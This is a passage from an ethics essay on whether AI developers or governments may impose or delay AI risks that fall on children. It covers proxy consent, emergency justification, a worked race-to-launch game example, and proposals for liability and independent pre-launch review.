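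The danger from repeated releases is probably lower, because new models share methods with old ones and some of the risks overlap. Even so, anyone who wants to use a Faust parameter should apply it to the whole course of AI development, because accepting the risk of one release doesn't mean accepting the risk of all of them, just as a mother who lets her son make one dangerous dive hasn't agreed to 35.

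### Nobody authorised delay either

When people ask what gives companies the right to release AI models, Aaronson replies that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or cars. He also asks "by what right does anyone take it away?" now that people have seen what AI can do.

If faster AI progress could cure a girl with cystic fibrosis, slowing it down exposes her to a risk of death that no proxy accepted for her. If exposing a child to any risk requires a proxy's authority, both going ahead and slowing down require it, and neither has it. The requirement would therefore forbid both, although one of them has to happen.

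A common answer is that imposing a new danger differs from leaving an old one in place. A surgeon may not kill a healthy child to save five others with her organs, though the five will otherwise die. Research ethics relies on the same distinction when it allows a parent to refuse to enrol her daughter in a study without giving a reason, even if future patients are worse off as a result.

This answer works well for a company that decides to wait, but less well for a government that makes every company wait. Holding back a lifeguard is worse than failing to swim out to a drowning child yourself. A legal ban on AI research resembles holding back the lifeguard, since it stops people who might otherwise have found a cure.

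Suppose a lifeguard wants to reach a drowning child by driving a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers. A bystander could stop him to protect the swimmers, without permission from the child or her parents. But the bystander should let him go if the boat had only a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting anyone, and couldn't justify stopping him from swimming out instead. By the same reasoning, a ban on dangerous AI development needs no proxy's authority, but it does need a real danger to prevent, and it shouldn't extend to safe medical research.

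The distinction between new and existing dangers matters most when they fall on different children, and less when one child bears both, which is why doctors may amputate a gangrenous leg. The girl with cystic fibrosis might reasonably accept a new danger from AI to escape the one she already has, but her healthy classmates would face the new danger too.

Delay can also do harm that its supporters don't foresee. Aaronson thinks that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s made it so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel, which caused much of today's climate change. Nuclear power also became expensive for other reasons, so he may blame the activists too much. Still, the example shows that supporters of a delay should have to justify it. Supporters and opponents of delay remain in different positions, because a country that was wrong to stop building reactors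 can start again. People could lift a pause on AI too, although that would be too late for anyone who had died in the meantime.

### Justification without authorisation

If delay can be right without anyone's authority, perhaps going ahead can be too, as public emergencies suggest. Suppose a river is about to flood a city of a million people, and engineers cut the bank upstream so that the water spreads over a valley where 50 families live. The families haven't agreed, and some of their children are too young to agree. The engineers may still be right to do it, even if each child in the valley then faces a small risk of drowning that her parents had no authority to accept. An emergency can therefore justify exposing children to more risk than any proxy could authorise.

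But the engineers need good evidence that the city is about to flood and that sandbags wouldn't be enough to prevent it. They should warn the families and help them leave, and the city should pay for their houses. If the engineers own land that would become more valuable when the valley floods, someone else should make the decision.

For AI, the closest thing to the flood would be a disaster that AI could prevent, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. It would have to endanger children more than AI does. Aaronson's estimates give the right kind of reason, but a rough guess that AI is at least as likely to save humanity as to destroy it is much weaker evidence than a gauge that shows the river rising. Ordinary disease is a poor candidate for an emergency, at least for a healthy child, who has time to wait for safer methods. A company also has no equivalent to evacuating the valley.

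AI companies may say instead that the emergency is the race itself, because if they stop, a more reckless rival will go ahead. The economist David Tan analyses this reasoning mathematically in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). The paper considers a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe harms all competitors equally, whoever causes it.

In a simplified example, two companies could each launch a system with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and each company loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. If one company launches, it expects to gain 90 from the prize and lose 100 from the danger, for a total of minus 10. If it waits and its rival launches, it still expects to lose 100 but has no chance of the prize. Launching is therefore better by 90. This would be true even if the loss from a catastrophe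 were a million, because the danger is the same either way. Yet if neither launched, both would be at zero, which is better than minus 10.

The argument that others will do it anyway favours launching no matter how terrible the catastrophe would be. It may explain why companies race, but it can't show that the risk is worth taking, let alone for a child, who faces the same 10% chance of catastrophe whoever wins and may get no share of the prize. A company would have a better argument if its own system carried only a 5% risk, because winning would then halve the danger. But competitors all tend to believe their own system is the safer one. According to Häggström, OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI.

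The race may not be inevitable either. Tan cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which competitors who choose before the race begins can reach stable cooperation if the expected loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan assumes that the race is already under way, and finds that governments could still remove the incentive to launch too early by making developers liable for unsafe launches or by having the winner share the prize. People who could agree to such measures but don't have a weaker claim that necessity justifies the risk.

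After an ordinary emergency, a court or a public inquiry can decide whether the officials were right. That gives officials a reason to be careful and lets the families in the valley claim compensation. After an existential catastrophe, no one could make that judgement. Tan notes that no one could enforce liability either, though it can deter a developer beforehand. An independent body would therefore have to examine the justification before the launch, with access to the evidence and the power to refuse. If the developers couldn't persuade that body, they would have to stop the work that creates the danger, but they could continue searching for new antibiotics.
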